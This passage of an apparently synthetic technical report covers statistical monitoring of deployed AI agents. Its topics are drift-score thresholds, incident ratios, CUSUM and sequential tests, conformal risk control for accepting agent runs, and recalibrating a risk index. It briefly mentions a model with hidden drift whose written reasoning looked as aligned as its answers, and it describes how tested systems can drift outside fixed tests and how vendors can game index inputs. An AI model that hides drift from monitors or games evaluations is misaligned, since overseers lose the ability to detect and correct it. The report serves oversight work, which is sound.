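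4. To set the threshold, a program draws random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs 1,000 times. It sets the threshold at the drift score that these samples exceed only 5% of the time.
5. A score above the threshold leads to a review by a person, and a score above 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent out of service.

The threshold depends on the sample sizes in step 4 because the variance of the comparison grows with 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut splits the 500 approved runs into halves, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 and makes the threshold too low. In the simulation, the shortcut flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the top tier.

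With the correct threshold, the detector flagged all seven agents with drift and none of the ten without it. This supports the method for setting the threshold, but not the claim that the detector finds harmful drift in practice, because the embeddings were random numbers rather than agent output and the simulated drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The detector also compares averages, so one dangerous run in 100,000 would barely change the result. Written reasoning may not reveal drift either. In Kaplan's model with hidden drift, the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers.

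### Counting incidents against expectation

All these monitors measure changes in the system or its behaviour. To find out whether the incident rate has changed, the company has to count incidents, which is slow. Suppose the high band of the invented fleet completes 20,000 runs after an update, about ten weeks of work, without an incident. At the old rate of 6 per 100,000 runs, the company would have expected 1.2 incidents, and the chance of none is e^−1.2, or 30%. If the rate has doubled, the chance is still 9%. Ten weeks without an incident are therefore only about three times as likely at the old rate as at double that rate.

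The ratio of observed to expected incidents combines evidence from all bands:

ratio = observed incidents ÷ sum over bands of (runs × old rate)

With the fleet's usual mix of work, the expected number of incidents in a quarter of 250,000 runs is 3.75. If 8 occur, the ratio of observed to expected incidents is 2.1. The chance of 8 or more at the old rates is 4%, or 7% after allowing for uncertainty in those rates, which are based on only 15 incidents. If the company had moved 50,000 runs from low-band to high-band agents that quarter, the expected number would be 6.5 and the ratio only 1.2, so the change in tasks would explain most of the increase. Incidents not yet reported lower the ratio, so the company should wait for late reports or reduce the expected number accordingly.

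Repeated checking causes false alarms. If the company ran a separate test each month with a 5% false alarm rate, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids separate monthly decisions by adding up the evidence. For detecting a doubled rate, the rule after each month is

S = max(0, previous S + 0.69 × incidents − expected incidents)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Incidents push S up, and runs without incidents pull it down, but never below zero. The company investigates when S exceeds a limit, here 3. The fleet expects 1.25 incidents a month. If five months bring 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3 incidents, S goes from 0 to 0.83, 0.97, 2.49 and 3.32, and the alarm sounds in the fifth month.

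A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. If incidents are independent and the company updates S after every run instead of once a month, a chart of the whole fleet with a limit of 3 raises a false alarm every 4.6 years on average and detects a doubled rate after about 4.7 months. For the high band alone, detection takes about a year. The same chart would detect a doubling of the 150 boundary crossings a year assumed earlier in about two weeks, but it would raise two false alarms a year unless the company set a higher limit, and it would measure crossings rather than harm. Updating S only once a month, as in the example, would delay detection for the fleet by about two months.

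A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some sequential tests limit the chance of ever giving one, however often the company looks. One such test uses

M = 2^(incidents since the update) × e^−(expected incidents)

which measures how much better a doubled rate explains the record than the old rate does. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. After the high band's 20,000 clean runs, M is 0.30. After the five months above, with 13 incidents where 6.25 were expected, M is 15.8, so this test has not yet raised an alarm although the CUSUM chart has. A long quiet period also pushes M close to zero, which delays detection of a later change, so the company should restart the test at every known update.

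### ToolChain-CRC

*ToolChain-CRC* uses conformal risk control to decide which runs an agent may finish without help. It starts from a score between 0 and 1 for each step, such as a low confidence in a search result or an error from a tool, and combines them:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_T)

For the made-up run with step scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, the result is 0.985. Many mild steps can also raise the result, so ten steps of 0.10 give 0.65. Another version uses a weighted average of the step scores.

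The method accepts runs whose score is at or below a threshold and intervenes in the others, for example by repeating the search or asking a person. To set the threshold, an analyst collects n past runs, checks which of them failed, and picks the highest threshold for which

(1 + accepted runs that failed) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 past runs and a target of 8%, the rule may accept at most 79 failures. The chance that the next run is both accepted and a failure is then at most 8%, apart from a small error because the analyst tries only a limited set of thresholds. This guarantee holds for any kind of agent, even if the steps within a run depend on each other. But it assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a model update breaks this assumption.

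To handle drift, *ToolChain-CRC* gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. The effective sample size shows how much evidence is left:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If 50 of 1,000 past runs share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 50. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because the limit is the target plus an allowance for how far current runs differ from the weighted past ones. This allowance assumes that similar runs have similar risks, and an entirely new kind of attack could violate that assumption.

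The experiments used a target of 8% and then made searches and tools less reliable. The table gives the share of accepted failures after that change. The question-answering tests used SQuAD, a public set of questions about text passages.

| Experiment | Score for the final answer only | Run score, fixed threshold | Full method | Interventions, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7%, including the stable period |
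| SQuAD search test | 31.7% | About 0% | About 0% | 68.6% |
| SQuAD agent with scripted checks | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |
| SQuAD agent in a live loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

Scoring whole runs brought most of the improvement. Adjusting for drift made a large difference only in the live loop, where the method intervened in 86.4% of runs. The paper's 5.5% figure is the share of all runs that were accepted and then failed. Since the method accepted only 13.6% of runs, about 40% of the accepted runs failed. A company could therefore meet its target even if the accepted runs were unreliable.

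In a separate check of the drift allowance, the median was 67.5 percentage points on top of an 8% target, so the method guaranteed almost nothing. The observed share of accepted failures was only 0.3%, but the method achieved this by intervening in 97.7% of runs. The paper presents the allowance as a warning that the old data no longer fit, and it is useful for that purpose.

*ToolChain-CRC* also includes an alarm that can stop a run before its final answer. Like the sequential test above, it multiplies evidence step by step and limits the chance of a false alarm to a level chosen in advance. The proof of this limit uses the audited failure at each step, which a firm often learns only later, and it no longer applies if the firm substitutes the risk score. The paper reports failures and interventions in its experiments but not how early the alarm sounds.

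None of the experiments used production traffic, and even the live loop used scripted tools rather than a commercial language model. Rare incidents are another problem, because for a target of 6 per 100,000 the formula needs at least 16,666 checked runs, with no failures among those it accepts.

### Recalibrating or rebuilding the index

A company that finds drift can repair either the index itself or the map from its scores to incident rates. The smallest repair shifts the map's intercept, which multiplies every predicted rate by the same factor. This is suitable when the base rate has changed and the ratio of observed to expected incidents is about the same in every band. If the fleet has 15 incidents in a year, the 95% interval for the factor runs from 0.56 to 1.65 times its estimate, which is narrow enough to correct a fourfold error but not a 30% one.

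Refitting the slope changes how far apart the bands are. It is appropriate when the ratio differs between low and high bands, and it needs incidents in both. The slope of 1.5 estimated earlier for the fleet has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3, so the company can't rule out the original slope. Narrowing the interval to ±0.4 would take about 60 incidents, or four years of data.

A company should rebuild the index if its ranking has failed or if it lacks an important input, such as the model version. Incident data from one fleet will almost never be enough to estimate new weights for a dozen inputs, so the company has to rely on tests of how the index is built and on surrogate outcomes, and treat the new index as unvalidated.

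Right after an update, the company has too little data for any of these repairs. It can keep the old rate as a prior but give it less weight. If the high band's old rate counts for 50,000 runs instead of 100,000, then 20,000 clean runs lower the estimate from 6 to 4.3 per 100,000. The company should also store each version of the map with its dates, so that later tests use the predictions in force when each run took place.

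### Drift that the index causes

When buyers or regulators use an index, vendors have a reason to improve whatever it measures, so the index can change the agents it scores. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for a fixed set of tests while their models drift in ways the tests don't cover. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

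Some inputs are easy to improve without reducing risk. *Recursive Governance* counts the tools an agent declares. A vendor that merges three irreversible trading tools into one lowers the weighted tool count from 15 to 5, although the agent can still make the same trades. Under AIRQ, a vendor can raise a defence rating by publishing evidence for a control it already had, which helps buyers but does not make the control stronger. A company can check whether agents with improved scores also cross fewer boundaries afterwards. If they don't, their risk may not have fallen.

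Adding safeguards to high-scoring agents makes a good index look worse, as noted earlier, and can also mislead recalibration. Suppose the company requires approval for every high-band agent, and the band's rate falls from 6 to 1 per 100,000 runs while the medium band, without approval, stays at 2. A map refitted to these data would make the high band look safer than the medium band. If the company then removed the approval step, the high band's rate would return to 6.

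To prevent this, the company can keep two predictions for each agent, one with its current safeguards and one without. The second is hard to check once the safeguard is in place, but the company can use the approval log. If clerks rejected five messages that would have caused harm, the company can add these to the one incident that got through and recover the original rate of 6, though this depends on the clerks' judgement of what would have happened. For a stronger test, the company can introduce the safeguard for five randomly chosen high-band agents first and for the other five some months later, then compare the two groups' boundary crossings in the meantime. Delaying a safeguard in this way is acceptable only where possible harm is small and easy to reverse.
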